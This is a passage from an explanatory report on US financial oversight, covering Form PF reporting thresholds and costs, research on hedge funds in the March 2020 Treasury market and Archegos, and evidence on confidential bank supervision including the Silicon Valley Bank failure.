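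In February 2024 the two commissions rewrote much of the form, partly to address gaps in the data. Many hedge funds use a master-feeder structure, in which several feeder funds collect money from different investors and pass it to one master fund that does the trading. Advisers could report these funds together or separately, and the commissions found that this choice obscured risks and made filings hard to compare. The 2024 amendments generally require separate reporting, along with more detail on counterparties, industries, turnover and volatility. Mondaq's *SEC and CFTC Adopt Another Round of Amendments to Form PF* notes that they also move the large hedge fund and liquidity fund filers from fiscal to calendar quarters, which would put their figures on common dates.

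No adviser has yet had to use the new version. The commissions postponed the compliance date from 12 March 2025 to 12 June 2025, then to 1 October 2025, and then to 1 October 2026, according to Taft's *SEC and Commodity Futures Trading Commission Reverse Course on Form PF Amendments*. In August 2026 they postponed it again, to 1 July 2027, in the SEC and CFTC's *Form PF; Reporting Requirements for All Filers and Large Hedge Fund Advisers* (2026). Until then advisers may keep using the older form. Morrison Foerster's *Form PF Amendments Compliance Date Extension* (2026) reports that the commissions wanted to spare advisers the cost of building systems for questions that might soon be removed.

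Paul Atkins, the SEC's chairman, has called the 2024 amendments a "massive burden", according to Taft. In the press release that Newsfile carried, he said earlier changes often brought regulators no matching benefit. The form's question about reusing collateral is evidence for his view. Since 2011, large hedge fund advisers have had to report the percentage of received collateral that they may reuse, and how much they have reused. Their contracts often express the limit differently, so many advisers answered with rough estimates such as 0% or 100%. The SEC and CFTC kept the question in 2024 and now propose to delete it because the answers are unreliable.

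The April 2026 proposal would remove many other questions, but its largest savings would come from raising two thresholds. The filing threshold would rise to $1 billion in private fund assets, and the threshold for large hedge fund advisers would rise from $1.5 billion to $10 billion in hedge fund assets. The coverage figures below are shares of the gross assets in funds run by SEC-registered advisers.

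| | Current thresholds | Proposed thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Advisers that file | 3,999 | About 2,280 |
| Private fund assets covered | 96% | 94% |
| Large hedge fund advisers | 617 | About 227 |
| Hedge fund assets reported quarterly | 92% | 81% |
| Hedge fund assets reported in section 2 detail | 84% | 74% |

The first change looks easy to defend, since 43% of filers account for only two percentage points of assets. The commissions chose the $150 million threshold in 2011 to match an exemption in the registration rules. Private fund assets reported on the form have grown from $8 trillion in 2013 to more than $25 trillion.

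The second change would lose more information. The commissions say the $1.5 billion threshold covered just over 80% of the hedge fund industry when they adopted it, and that a $10 billion threshold would restore that coverage. They also acknowledge that too high a threshold could make them miss new trends and learn of trouble later. The invented fund's adviser, with $4 billion in gross assets, would still file section 1, but only once a year, and would no longer complete section 2 or send current reports. The SEC could still calculate that the fund's leverage was 4, but it would not know how fast the fund could sell its assets, so it could not calculate the $150 million shortfall.

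Total assets are also an imperfect guide to which funds are dangerous. The $10 billion test uses gross assets, so borrowing counts towards it, but the $500 million test for a qualifying fund uses net assets. A stand-alone fund with $400 million from investors and $11.6 billion in loans would have leverage of 30 but would not have to complete section 2 under either the current rules or the proposal. The commissions have asked whether there is a better way to cover heavily leveraged funds.

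The SEC estimates that the changes to regular filings would save advisers about $180 million a year, of which about $150 million would go to large hedge fund advisers that already file. It estimates that each quarterly filing now costs such an adviser $83,750, or $335,000 a year. For an adviser with exactly $1.5 billion in hedge fund assets, that is about $22 a year for every $100,000 it manages. An established smaller adviser pays about $10,600 a year. "Massive" seems too strong a word for these costs.

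The savings are also less certain than they look, because the SEC measures them against the 2024 version of the form, which advisers do not yet have to use. Part of the saving therefore comes from avoiding work that has not begun. The SEC expects the proposal to have little effect on the monitoring of systemic risk. It estimates filing costs in detail, but says it cannot quantify the cost of losing information if that expectation is wrong.

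While cutting other parts of the form, the commissions are considering new questions on private credit, which mostly means loans that funds make directly to companies, without a bank. The commissions cite estimates of the market's size that range from $1.5 trillion in 2024 to $3 trillion at the start of 2025, but Form PF does not define a private credit fund. The form's designers did not anticipate this market in 2011, and the slow progress of the 2024 amendments suggests that adding questions can take years. To keep the thresholds from becoming outdated again, the SEC would have its staff review them about every five years.

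Comments on the proposal closed on 23 June 2026, and the commissions appear not to have issued a final rule by early December. The Alternative Investment Management Association, a hedge fund trade group, expects them to finish before the end of June 2027, according to Chief Investment Officer's *SEC, CFTC Delay Hedge Fund Reporting Updates to 2027*. Unless they adopt a rule by then or postpone the date again, the full 2024 version will become mandatory on 1 July.

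## What did regulators learn from Form PF after 2008?

Regulators have used Form PF routinely since 2013, mostly to prepare examinations of advisers and to study market events after they happened. The SEC's annual reports to Congress for 2015, 2025 and 2026 do not describe a case in which officials used the filings to prevent problems in the wider financial system. Such cases could have gone unreported, because much of what the SEC does with the data is confidential.

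### Who received the data

According to the SEC's *Annual Staff Report Relating to the Use of Form PF Data* (2025), the largest hedge fund advisers began filing Form PF in July 2012, two years after Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, and the SEC did not have a full set of filings until March 2013. WatersTechnology's *As SEC Grows Analytics, Form PF Data Quality Should Sharpen* puts the first round at 2,305 advisers and 18,015 funds. SEC staff spent the early period on the filing system, data security and filers' questions, according to the summary of their first report in beSpacific's *SEC Report Relating to the Use of Data*.

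FSOC, the main intended user, got access to Form PF data through OFR in 2013, about five years after Lehman failed. The CFTC and the Federal Reserve now have access too. Foreign officials have received only totals. Between 2013 and 2015, the SEC sent such totals for large hedge funds to the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international group of finance officials, and to an association of securities regulators, according to the SEC's *Annual Staff Report Relating to the Use of Data* (2015).

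### What the SEC used it for

The annual reports are the main public record of how the SEC uses the filings, but they are not very informative. Staff describe examinations and investigations only in general terms because these are mostly non-public. Much of the SEC's *Annual Staff Report Relating to the Use of Form PF Data* (2026) also repeats the previous year's report word for word. The table lists the most specific claims in the three reports.

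| Use | What staff did | Result they report |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations | Compared an adviser's filing with what it told investors | Some deficiency letters, which list faults the adviser must fix |
| Suspicious returns | Looked for hedge funds whose returns were out of line with benchmarks | "Fraudulent or improper conduct", with no case named |
| Missing filings | Contacted advisers whose filings were late or looked wrong | Settlements with 13 advisers in 2018 for repeatedly failing to file |
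| Rule-writing | Drew on the data for changes to money market fund rules in 2014, and on their experience with it for a new form on mutual funds' holdings in 2015 | One rule and one proposed form |
| System-wide risk | Gave FSOC an analysis of short-term investment vehicles | Parts of it appeared in FSOC's 2024 annual report |

Form PF's value is easiest to see in examinations. Before a visit, examiners check whether the adviser's holdings, borrowing and counterparties fit the strategy it described to investors. A fund that promises modest borrowing in its sales documents but reports heavy borrowing on Form PF will have to explain the difference. Software now combines each adviser's Form PF and Form ADV data into a summary for examiners.

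Form PF's link to fraud cases is less certain. The SEC announced charges from its inquiry into suspicious returns in December 2011, seven months before it received the first Form PF, so the inquiry could find misconduct without the form. Staff also say that reviews of Form PF data have led to examinations and investigations "in certain cases", but they do not say how many, or whether these would have happened without the data. The 13 settlements are well documented, but they show only that the SEC notices when advisers do not file.

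FSOC's own use of the data is harder to trace. In 2016 it published a review of hedge fund borrowing that drew on Form PF, and it set up an interagency working group to study the subject further. The group later stopped meeting until Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen revived it in 2021. When FSOC updated the analysis of short-term investment vehicles for its 2025 annual report, it used the SEC's public statistics instead of the confidential filings, so industry totals were evidently enough for that purpose.

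### How well the form measures risk

In *Gauging Form PF* (2015), Flood, Monin and Bandyopadhyay, economists with access to the filings, tested how different two funds could be and still give regulators the same answers. They simulated market-neutral portfolios of listed shares, in which bets on rising prices balanced bets on falling ones. They looked for the riskiest and safest portfolios that would produce similar filings, and found that funds with dissimilar risks could report similar figures.

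Suppose two funds each own $1 billion of shares and have bet against another $1 billion. One owns an oil company and bets against a similar one, so the effects of a change in the oil price largely cancel out. The other owns oil companies and bets against airlines, so a rise in the oil price could help both sides and a fall could hurt both. The two funds would look identical on a form that asks only for total long and short positions in shares. The SEC explained in 2015 that large advisers answered Form PF's questions about types of asset and did not list each holding.

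Options widen the gap, because their value can change abruptly when the price of the underlying share moves. A follow-up for OFR, *Form PF and Hedge Funds* (2016), added share options to the simulated portfolios and again adjusted the portfolios until they looked identical on the form. Actual risk varied especially widely among portfolios without a reported value at risk, an estimate of the loss that a fund should exceed on only a small share of days. Because these results come from simulations, they show the limits of what the form can detect, but not how often real funds with very different risks have looked alike.

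Other research has described parts of the industry about which little was known. In 2017, SEC economist Daniel Hiltgen found that most private liquidity funds had made no formal commitment to follow the risk limits for public money market funds, but the vast majority held portfolios that stayed within them. This reassuring finding would have been hard to establish without the filings.

Research of this kind tends to be published long after the filings it uses. In August 2024, George Aragon, Tolga Ergun and Giulio Girardi published a paper, based on filings from 2013 to 2017, on how hedge funds manage cash and withdrawals. Even the SEC's quarterly statistics are typically at least six months old when published.

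### The Treasury market in March 2020

The best-known studies of Form PF data concern March 2020, when investors rushed to sell US government bonds (Treasuries) as the pandemic spread. The economist Kashyap and his co-authors describe how the selling overwhelmed dealers, the firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell bonds, and trading costs jumped. The Federal Reserve bought bonds on a very large scale to calm the market. Hedge funds were among the sellers, and many had been running the cash-futures basis trade.

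The invented bond fund in the Form PF example was making this trade. It bought bonds and sold futures to lock in the gap between the futures price and the cost of buying the bonds and holding them until delivery. The gap is tiny, so funds borrow most of the purchase price through repos, which are very short-term loans secured by the bonds.

The trade can fail before delivery in two main ways. If futures prices rise faster than bond prices, the fund must pay cash on its futures at once, but it doesn't receive its gain on the bonds until it sells them. The lenders can also demand a bigger haircut, the gap between the value of the bonds and the size of the loan. With a haircut of 2%, a fund can hold $50 of bonds for every $1 of its own money. If the haircut rises to 4%, the fund must find another $1 or sell half the bonds.

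Banegas, Monin and Petrasek (2021), in *Sizing hedge funds' Treasury market activities and holdings*, used Form PF to measure how much of the Treasury market hedge funds held. Large hedge funds' Treasury exposures doubled between early 2018 and February 2020, to $1.45 trillion long and $0.94 trillion short. The basis trade would increase both long and short positions, but so would other strategies. Advisers had reported bonds and derivatives as a single total, so the economists had to devise a way to separate them. Analysts could therefore see from the form that exposures were growing quickly, but would have had to do extra work to find out which positions were growing.

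Kruttli, Monin and colleagues (2021), in *Hedge Fund Treasury Trading and Funding Fragility*, then examined what happened to the funds in March. The average fund that traded Treasuries lost 7% that month and cut its Treasury exposure by close to 20%. Because the filings identify how much each large fund borrows from each lender, Kruttli and colleagues could test whether this happened because lenders had pulled their money, as they had threatened to do with other borrowers in earlier crises. They found that repo volumes and haircuts had hardly changed, and that the large, more heavily regulated dealers had provided a disproportionate share of the funding.

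The 2024 revision of *LTCM Redux*, by Kruttli, Monin and colleagues, traces the retreat to the funds themselves. The funds built up cash and cut back their trades although their credit was stable and few investors were withdrawing money. Their reported value-at-risk figures suggest that they were obeying their own risk limits. A 2022 draft also pointed to withdrawals that the funds expected later. After the Federal Reserve stepped in, the funds' returns recovered quickly but their Treasury trading did not. If this account is right, tighter rules on how much banks lend to hedge funds would not by themselves have kept the funds in the market. This is probably the most useful finding published from the filings, and nobody could have established it from public data.

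Economists still disagree about how much the hedge funds mattered. The FSB estimated that funds unwinding the basis trade sold about $90 billion of government debt, while foreign investors, mainly central banks, sold almost $300 billion, according to The News International's *US hedge funds under scrutiny over role in March bond market ructions*. The FSB concluded that the hedge fund sales had worsened the disruption. Marco Di Maggio, a finance professor at Harvard, argued that hedge funds were too small a part of the market to have driven the disruption and that foreign sellers mattered more, according to Institutional Investor's *A Harvard Researcher Found Hedge Funds Weren't to Blame*. The two views are partly compatible, because hedge funds could have worsened a disruption they did not start.

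### Did the data give a warning?

The filing dates suggest that the SEC held most of the relevant numbers before the crisis. An adviser whose quarter ended on 31 December 2019 had to report by 29 February 2020, and its monthly figures would have covered most of the two-year rise in Treasury exposure. The figures for February 2020, when exposure peaked, were not due until 30 May, well after the crisis. Kruttli and colleagues first posted their study in April 2021, more than a year after the events it explains.

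Nobody outside government can tell whether an official added up the numbers in early March 2020. Neither of the two most recent annual reports mentions the basis trade. In this respect the episode resembles 1998, when the CFTC had LTCM's leverage on file and did nothing with it.

It is also unclear what an official who had noticed could have done. Rapid growth in a trade does not reveal when it will go wrong, and few people in January 2020 expected a pandemic to close the economy. The SEC has no general power to tell a hedge fund to borrow less. FSOC can place a nonbank financial company under Federal Reserve supervision, but it has never done this to a hedge fund. Bank supervisors can press the banks that lend to hedge funds, but according to Kruttli and colleagues, the lending held up. An AI regulator that copied the form without the power to act on the answers would be in much the same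 position.

The basis trade later grew again. In an August 2023 Federal Reserve note, Daniel Barth, Jay Kahn and Robert Mann examined whether the trade was "back". They relied largely on data that arrive faster than Form PF, including the CFTC's weekly totals of futures positions. For spotting this risk, a public weekly total may be more useful than a detailed confidential filing that arrives two months late.

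### Archegos

Archegos Capital Management, which collapsed in March 2021, never had to file Form PF. It managed the fortune of its founder, Bill Hwang, which made it a family office, and the Dodd-Frank Act required the SEC to exempt family offices from the rules for investment advisers. Archegos had used swaps to make very large bets on a few companies, such as the broadcaster ViacomCBS. In these contracts, a bank pays the client any gain on a share and the client pays the bank any loss. The banks held the shares, so Archegos did not appear in public records as an owner, and each bank knew only about its own swaps with Archegos.

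US prosecutors say that Archegos's positions grew from about $10 billion to more than $160 billion in the year before its collapse. When the share prices fell, Archegos could not meet the banks' demands for cash, and the banks rushed to sell the shares. Together they lost more than $10 billion, including about $5.5 billion at Credit Suisse.

Some opponents of the 2026 proposal cite this case. Frank Mint, a retail investor, wrote to the SEC that failures like Archegos show how problems can stay hidden until they spill into the wider market. But Archegos did not have to file the form because of its legal status, and it would have been far above any of the thresholds under discussion. The case instead supports extending the filing requirement to large family offices. After the collapse, Congress considered a bill to require them to register with the SEC but did not pass it.

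Filing might not have been enough even if Archegos had been a hedge fund adviser. Its figures for 31 December 2020 would have reached the SEC by 1 March 2021, a little over three weeks before the collapse. They would probably have shown heavy borrowing, but not the growth in the final months or the names of the shares. The SEC did not require funds to report a missed margin call within 72 hours until 2023, and such a report would have arrived when the banks were already selling. The banks' supervisors were the officials best placed to act, because the banks could have asked Archegos for its total positions and refused to trade if it would not disclose them.

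### Was it worth the cost?

The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, has complained that earlier amendments to Form PF often brought regulators no matching benefit. His complaint concerns the amendments rather than the whole form, and even so it is hard to test. No adviser has yet had to file under the 2024 amendments, so regulators have had no chance to learn whether that information is useful. The current reports that the SEC added in 2023 are a better test. Thirteen months after they began, the SEC's staff said only that data including these reports "has the potential to capture new developments". That gives Atkins some support, but it may also reflect how little the staff disclose.

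In 2024 the SEC and CFTC had reached nearly the opposite conclusion, writing that they and FSOC had found "significant information gaps" in the form after more than a decade of using it. Both agencies had new leadership by the time they proposed the 2026 cuts, but the filings had changed little.

Hester Peirce, an SEC commissioner, supports the cuts. In *“PF” Stands for Please Fix*, Peirce (2026) says that she has heard calls to fix the form since she joined the commission and that it generates a lot of data at great expense. The MFA (2026), the hedge fund managers' trade association, says that the data are also worse than they look, because advisers often have to construct answers from assumptions that differ from one filer to the next, which makes the results hard to compare. It wants advisers to report on a consolidated basis, as they do when monitoring their own risk.

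This is a disagreement about design, since the commissions decided in 2024 that letting advisers combine related funds had concealed risks. Researchers could use the method of Flood and colleagues to simulate portfolios under both kinds of reporting and compare how much risk each leaves undetected. The SEC does not appear to have published such a comparison.

The fullest defence of the form comes from Better Markets (2026), a non-profit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation. It makes several arguments, and they are not equally good:

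- **Coverage will fall.** Better Markets says that the share of assets covered is "sure to decline" if the thresholds rise and then stay fixed. The record points the other way. Coverage of large hedge fund advisers has risen since 2011, because growth pushes more of them over a fixed line.
- **Smaller funds can be dangerous together.** It quotes a 2012 study by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, which warned about large numbers of small and medium-sized funds pursuing similar strategies. This is a stronger point. The basis trade was a strategy that many funds shared, and the March 2020 studies depended on detailed filings from large funds. Under the proposal far fewer advisers would file in that detail, so a repeat of those studies would miss more of the market.
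- **Other filings are no substitute.** Better Markets points out that if Form ADV, which exempt advisers would still file, held the same information, nobody would need Form PF.
- **The timing is bad.** Investors have been trying to get out of private credit funds, and Better Markets thinks that regulators should want more information about private markets at such a moment.

In *Form PF; Reporting Requirements for All Filers and Private Credit Funds*, a joint letter, SIFMA and other trade groups concede that more detailed reporting has helped regulators monitor private credit funds and understand their effects on markets and investors. They add that the existing form already supplies comprehensive data. That claim is hard to reconcile with the fact that the form does not define a private credit fund.

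Cost estimates alone cannot show whether Form PF is worthwhile. By the SEC's estimates, 617 large hedge fund advisers paying $335,000 a year each would spend about $207 million in total. If a financial crisis costs $100 billion, the filings would pay for themselves by reducing the annual chance of one by about 0.2 percentage points, an effect too small to measure. A sceptic can fairly reply that the effect is zero if nobody acts on the data, and the public record contains little to refute this. Defenders can point to the examinations and to the March 2020 research, which corrected a plausible mistake about why hedge funds sold.

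Advisers have been much more active than anyone else in this argument. The SEC's *Comments on Form PF; Reporting Requirements for All Filers* (2026) lists 17 memoranda of meetings with SEC officials between July and October. One meeting was with Better Markets, and the other 16 were with trade groups, investment firms or law firms. Secrecy probably contributes to this imbalance, because advisers know what each filing costs them, while most of the people the data might protect have never seen it.

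## Did confidential bank supervision work after 2008?

Bank supervisors can tell a bank to change and punish it if it refuses. The SEC lacks that power over hedge funds, so the supervisors' record is a better test of whether confidential information leads officials to act. Daniel Tarullo, a Harvard law professor who led the Federal Reserve's work on bank regulation as a governor from 2009 to 2017, notes in *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* (July 2026) that the public usually gets a view of supervision only after a bank has failed. Since 1991 each banking agency's inspector general has had to investigate every failure that costs the deposit insurance fund a material sum. Nearly all of those banks were small, and nobody writes public reports on banks that examiners steered away from failure.

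### Do examiners know more than investors?

In *Comparing Market and Supervisory Assessments of Bank Performance*, Berger, Davies and Flannery (2000) compared how well confidential government assessments and the stock and bond markets predicted later changes in the performance of large US bank holding companies. Supervisors generally did worse than either market, except when their assessment came from a recent on-site inspection.

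Supervisors and bond rating agencies each had information that would have helped the other forecast a bank's condition. Supervisors' views had little connection with share prices. Berger and colleagues think these patterns partly reflect different incentives. Supervisors and bondholders both want to know whether the bank can pay its debts, whereas shareholders also gain when a risky bet succeeds.

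Investors seem to learn some of what examiners find, even though the ratings are secret. In a 1998 study, Berger and Davies found that the market reacted before supervisors upgraded a bank's rating but after they downgraded one. A plausible reason is that managers announce good news themselves and leave examiners to discover bad news.

This research predates the 2008 crisis, and the largest banks now have permanent teams of supervisors. It still suggests that the value of a confidential assessment depends on how recently supervisors inspected the firm. A regulator that only collected forms would do no inspections, so it would lack the one advantage over investors that Berger and colleagues found.

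### Does examination change what banks do?

Supervisors spend more time on troubled banks, so simply comparing banks by how much attention they received would make supervision look harmful. To measure its effect, economists have had to find banks that received more or less attention for reasons unrelated to their health.

In *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser (2020) used records of how supervisors spend their time to show that the largest banks in each Federal Reserve district get more attention, even after allowing for size and risk. A bank near the top of one district might rank much lower in another, so the economists compared top-ranked banks with similar banks in other districts. The banks that got more attention made less risky loans and suffered less in industry downturns, but did not grow more slowly or earn less.

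John Kandrac and Bernd Schlusche (2021) studied a sudden drop in supervision. In 1983 a federal office that oversaw savings and loan associations in several southern states moved from Little Rock to Dallas. Many of its staff left rather than move, and examinations became less frequent. The associations in that region then took more risk than others, and more of them failed.

*The Death of a Regulator* (João Granja and Christian Leuz, 2024) studies the opposite change. The Dodd-Frank Act abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision, which had a reputation for leniency, and moved its banks to stricter supervisors. Those banks then increased their small-business lending by roughly 10%. Granja and Leuz infer that strict examiners can correct poor management as well as restrain risk.

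Tarullo concludes from this literature that supervision has made banks safer, but he doubts that it is strong enough to offset serious weaknesses at banks that comply with the rules. None of these studies tests the effect of secrecy, because the banks in every comparison had confidential examinations. The results suggest that examination helps, but they don't show whether public examination would work better or worse.

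### What happened when regulators published results

Stress tests are the main exception to supervisory secrecy. Supervisors estimate how much each bank would lose in a hypothetical severe recession and how much capital it would have left. In 2009 they tested the 19 largest bank holding companies and published each one's result on 7 May. Ten of them needed to raise a combined total of about $75 billion.

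In *The Information Value of the Stress Test* (2014), Donald Morgan, Stavros Peristiani and Vanessa Savino studied share prices and found that investors had largely worked out beforehand which banks would fall short, but not by how much. Banks with larger gaps than investors expected had worse returns. Mark Flannery, Beverly Hirtle and Anna Kovner (2017) studied the later annual tests and found larger price movements and heavier trading around the announcements, especially for riskier banks. They found no sign that official disclosure discouraged investors and analysts from doing their own research.

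Publishing bad stress test results did not cause bank runs in 2009, but the government was supporting the banks. Tarullo notes that the Treasury put more than $200 billion of capital into hundreds of banks in 2008 and 2009, and it had promised more to any tested bank that could not raise the money privately. The episode is therefore weak evidence of what would happen to a bank without such support.

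The second exception is the formal enforcement order. In 1989, during the savings and loan crisis, Congress required the agencies to publish final orders, and it extended the requirement in 1990. *Observing Enforcement* (Kleymenova and Tomy, 2022) compares orders from before and after the change. After it, regulators issued more orders, intervened sooner and relied more on publicly observable signals. The orders also became longer and more standardised. The effect was stronger in counties where more people read newspapers, which suggests that regulators acted partly because they expected people to notice.

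Banks under published orders also improved their capital ratios and the quality of their loans, but failures came sooner. The earlier failures may not be a drawback of disclosure, since closing an insolvent bank sooner can cost the public less. In the 1980s, regulators let insolvent savings associations stay open while their losses grew. Kleymenova and Tomy tried to separate the effect of disclosure from that of the crisis, but the two overlapped, so their estimates call for some caution.

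Supervisors publish only formal orders. They can also use informal agreements, which stay confidential, and they chose that option for the bank whose collapse became the third-largest bank failure in US history.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), which served technology and life science companies, failed on 10 March 2023. The failure is unusually well documented because the Federal Reserve released many of the bank's examination letters and ratings. Federal Reserve staff who had not supervised the bank reviewed the failure in less than seven weeks. The Federal Reserve's *Preface* (2023) warns that they wrote with hindsight and that longer work might lead to different conclusions.

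SVB's assets grew from $71 billion to over $211 billion between 2019 and 2021, according to the Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways*, as start-ups deposited the money they had raised from investors. About 94% of its deposits were above the insurance limit, compared with about 45% for the industry. The bank put much of the money into government-backed bonds with an average duration of 6.2 years, so a one-point rise in interest rates would cut their value by roughly 6%. Rates rose steeply in 2022. In March, while they were rising, managers began removing the bank's hedges against higher rates because they were more worried about losing income if rates fell.

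At the end of 2022, SVB reported $15 billion of equity. Tarullo, drawing on work by the economist Andrew Metrick, puts the figure at minus $3 billion if the bonds are valued at market prices. The rules let a bank of SVB's size leave losses on these bonds out of its regulatory capital unless it sold them, so its official capital ratios stayed well above the minimum.

The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco supervised SVB together with the state regulator. About eight people covered the bank while it belonged to a group of regional banks, and their scheduled hours fell by more than 40% from 2017 to 2020. In 2021 SVB moved to the group for banks with more than $100 billion in assets, and the San Francisco Fed formed a new, larger team. From 2017 to 2021 supervisors gave the bank a satisfactory composite CAMELS grade of 2 and a liquidity grade of 1, the best possible.

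| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 November 2021 | The new team issues six findings on liquidity |
| 31 May 2022 | Supervisors issue three urgent findings, on the board, risk management and internal audit |
| June 2022 | Federal Reserve staff list SVB among the banks with the highest unrealised losses relative to capital |
| July 2022 | SVB falls short in its own liquidity stress test |
| 17 August 2022 | Supervisors cut the management and composite grades to 3, and liquidity to 2 |
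| October 2022 | Managers change the stress test's assumptions, which shrinks the reported shortfall |
| 15 November 2022 | Supervisors issue their first formal finding on interest-rate risk |
| 14 February 2023 | Staff brief the Board of Governors on SVB's interest-rate risk |
| 8 March 2023 | SVB announces a $1.8 billion loss on bond sales and a plan to raise capital |
| 9 March 2023 | Depositors withdraw more than $40 billion |
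| 10 March 2023 | California's regulator closes the bank |

Everything that supervisors did in this table before 8 March was confidential.

SVB had 31 open findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks, according to the *Executive Summary* of the Federal Reserve's review. Twelve were Matters Requiring Immediate Attention, which are more urgent than MRAs. The total is a misleading measure of how well examiners understood the danger. Judging by their titles on the Federal Reserve's list, 13 findings concerned computer systems, data or information security, six concerned liquidity, and only one concerned interest-rate risk. In 2020 and 2021, examiners noticed weaknesses in how the bank managed interest-rate risk, but raised them only as advice or verbal remarks. They planned to lower the bank's grade for market risk, but it failed before they did.

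Supervisors were also slow to act on what they did understand. In late 2021 the new team considered rating the bank's governance deficient. Colleagues in San Francisco and Washington decided that the evidence was too thin, because the previous team had given the bank a satisfactory grade only months earlier. Washington then allowed a six-month delay in issuing the ratings. After the August 2022 downgrade, supervisors began to draft a memorandum of understanding, an informal agreement that would have committed the bank to repairs. When the bank failed nearly seven months later, they had not yet sent it the memorandum. They were still circulating drafts among the two agencies' staff and lawyers, and considering whether to wait for the next examinations.

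Staff told the reviewers that since 2018 they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more proof before criticising them, though no written policy required this. Strong profits also made the warnings about management look less urgent. Internal oversight did not correct the problem, because officials in Washington rated San Francisco's supervision "Strong" or "Effective" every year from 2018 to 2022 and in 2022 praised the team's work on SVB.

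### Would publication have brought repair or a run?

Much of SVB's financial risk was public. Its accounts disclosed the market value of its bonds, and its regulatory reports showed how much it relied on uninsured deposits. Investors could have estimated its unrealized losses months before the run. They could not see the supervisors' grades and findings, the failed liquidity tests or managers' changes to their models. Secrecy therefore hid more about the quality of the bank's management than about its losses.

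Publishing the findings could plausibly have led SVB to fix its problems earlier. The reviewers found that its board often treated supervisors' criticisms as a compliance exercise. Senior managers' pay depended on short-term earnings and share returns and took no account of risk, so a published criticism that hurt the share price would have cost them money. In November 2021 the bank could still have sold bonds for close to what it had paid.

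Publishing only the grades would have done harm, however. Until August 2022 depositors would have read that supervisors considered the bank's liquidity strong.

By August 2022 the risk of a run was much greater because the bonds had lost a lot of value. A public announcement that the board was ineffective might have set off a run, as the bank's own announcement did in March 2023. The March run was exceptionally fast. Managers expected depositors to withdraw another $100 billion on 10 March, which would have brought the two-day total to about 85% of deposits. Washington Mutual lost $19 billion over 16 days in 2008. Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's Vice Chair for Supervision, wrote in a letter published with the review (Federal Reserve, 2023) that social media and instant withdrawals may have fundamentally changed the speed of runs.

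A run would also have threatened other banks. Signature Bank failed in the same week as SVB, and First Republic failed some weeks later after its uninsured depositors left.

Publication would probably have improved supervisors' behaviour more reliably than banks' behaviour. Kleymenova and Tomy found that regulators intervened sooner when the public could see their orders. If supervisors had been required to publish the age of each finding, they would have had to explain why a June 2019 finding on SVB's technology controls was still open in March 2023. The agencies could publish such figures without naming banks, but an industry average would have hidden that one bank had triple the usual number of findings.

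Stricter rules might have exposed the problem without disclosure of examiners' opinions. The pre-2019 requirements would have held SVB to a standard liquidity ratio, and Federal Reserve reviewers estimate it would have fallen about 9% short in December 2022 and 17% short in February 2023. Counting losses on the bonds it was willing to sell would have cut its regulatory capital by $1.9 billion. The rules that did apply had long transition periods, so the bank's first official stress test was not due until 2024.

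### Tarullo's assessment and a reply

Tarullo argues that these failures come from the way supervision works and would recur even under leaders who wanted it to be tough. He reasons that nobody can directly observe a bank's risk of failure, so regulators set requirements for things they can measure, such as capital. Banks can meet those requirements while becoming riskier. For example, early international capital rules required no capital for credit lines of up to one year, and many banks then offered lines lasting just under a year. He thinks supervisors should find such gaps and keep banks as safe as the rules intended.

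He gives several reasons why they often fail to do this:

- **Politics.** Few people want less lending in good times. When the agencies proposed guidance on commercial property loans in 2006, members of Congress from both parties complained that it would harm growth. More than 500 banks failed in the following years, many of them after heavy losses on such loans.
- **Resources.** The five largest bank holding companies had $2.3 trillion in assets in 1999 and $13.2 trillion in 2024. The number of OCC examiners grew by only about 27% over that period. The Federal Reserve announced plans in 2025 to cut its supervisory staff by 30%.
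- **Incentives.** Senior officials cannot easily check the judgement of staff inside a bank, so they impose procedures. Those procedures can discourage staff from using their judgement at all, while burdening banks with demands that do little for safety.

Incremental reforms might help at the margin, in his view, but AI tools may eventually be the best way to ease these problems.

Tarullo acknowledges that reports on failed banks cannot show how many failures supervisors prevented, and that hindsight makes reasonable decisions look foolish. He still thinks it telling that three of the 25 largest US banks failed within a few weeks. But this count overstates the case, because he also says that First Republic might well have survived if the other two had not failed. The studies of examination hours also suggest that ordinary supervision reduces risk at many banks that get no public attention.

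Jeremy Newell of the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, had earlier offered a different diagnosis. He told the House Oversight Committee in 2023 that examiners had drifted into something like management consulting. He thought they already had considerable powers and needed to focus them on core financial risks. Examiners' findings at SVB give him some support, since far more of them concerned technology than interest rates.

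The new rule on MRAs, which requires a link to material financial harm or a legal violation, follows similar reasoning. It might have prevented some of the less important findings at SVB, but it might also have blocked the most important ones, since the bank was profitable in May 2022 and supervisors did not think its poor governance threatened its safety. Tarullo and Newell agree that examiners spend effort on secondary matters, but a higher standard of proof could worsen the delays that the Federal Reserve's reviewers blamed for much of the failure.

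### From knowing to acting

Before SVB failed, senior officials had received analysis that named it. The Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics* includes the June 2022 list of banks with large unrealised losses, on which SVB was larger than any bank ranked above it. On 14 February 2023, staff told the Board of Governors in slides, since released by the Federal Reserve (2023), that SVB had "significant interest rate risk". The reviewers could not establish whether this analysis affected the bank's supervision.

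A law Congress passed after the savings and loan crisis requires regulators to take certain measures as a bank's capital falls below set levels. It did not force action at SVB, because the bank's official capital figure left out most of the losses on its bonds.

A second rule used a better measure, requiring SVB from July 2022 to hold enough liquid assets to cover 30 days of withdrawals in its own stress test. By the end of August it was about $18 billion short, according to the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*. In October managers changed two assumptions, which cut the required amount by about $13 billion. Supervisors knew of the change and planned to assess it in 2023. The reviewers concluded that the shortfall apparently broke the rule, and that supervisors should have ordered the bank to raise cash at once instead of accepting managers' description of the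 shortfall as "operational".

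## How well have regulators kept the data secret?

Bankers and officials can be punished under secrecy rules for disclosing supervisory information, but the rules don't keep hackers out. Known failures include break-ins by outsiders, misuse by employees, and leaks through officials who left for the industry. The list is probably incomplete, because agencies can report only the failures they notice.

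### Break-ins

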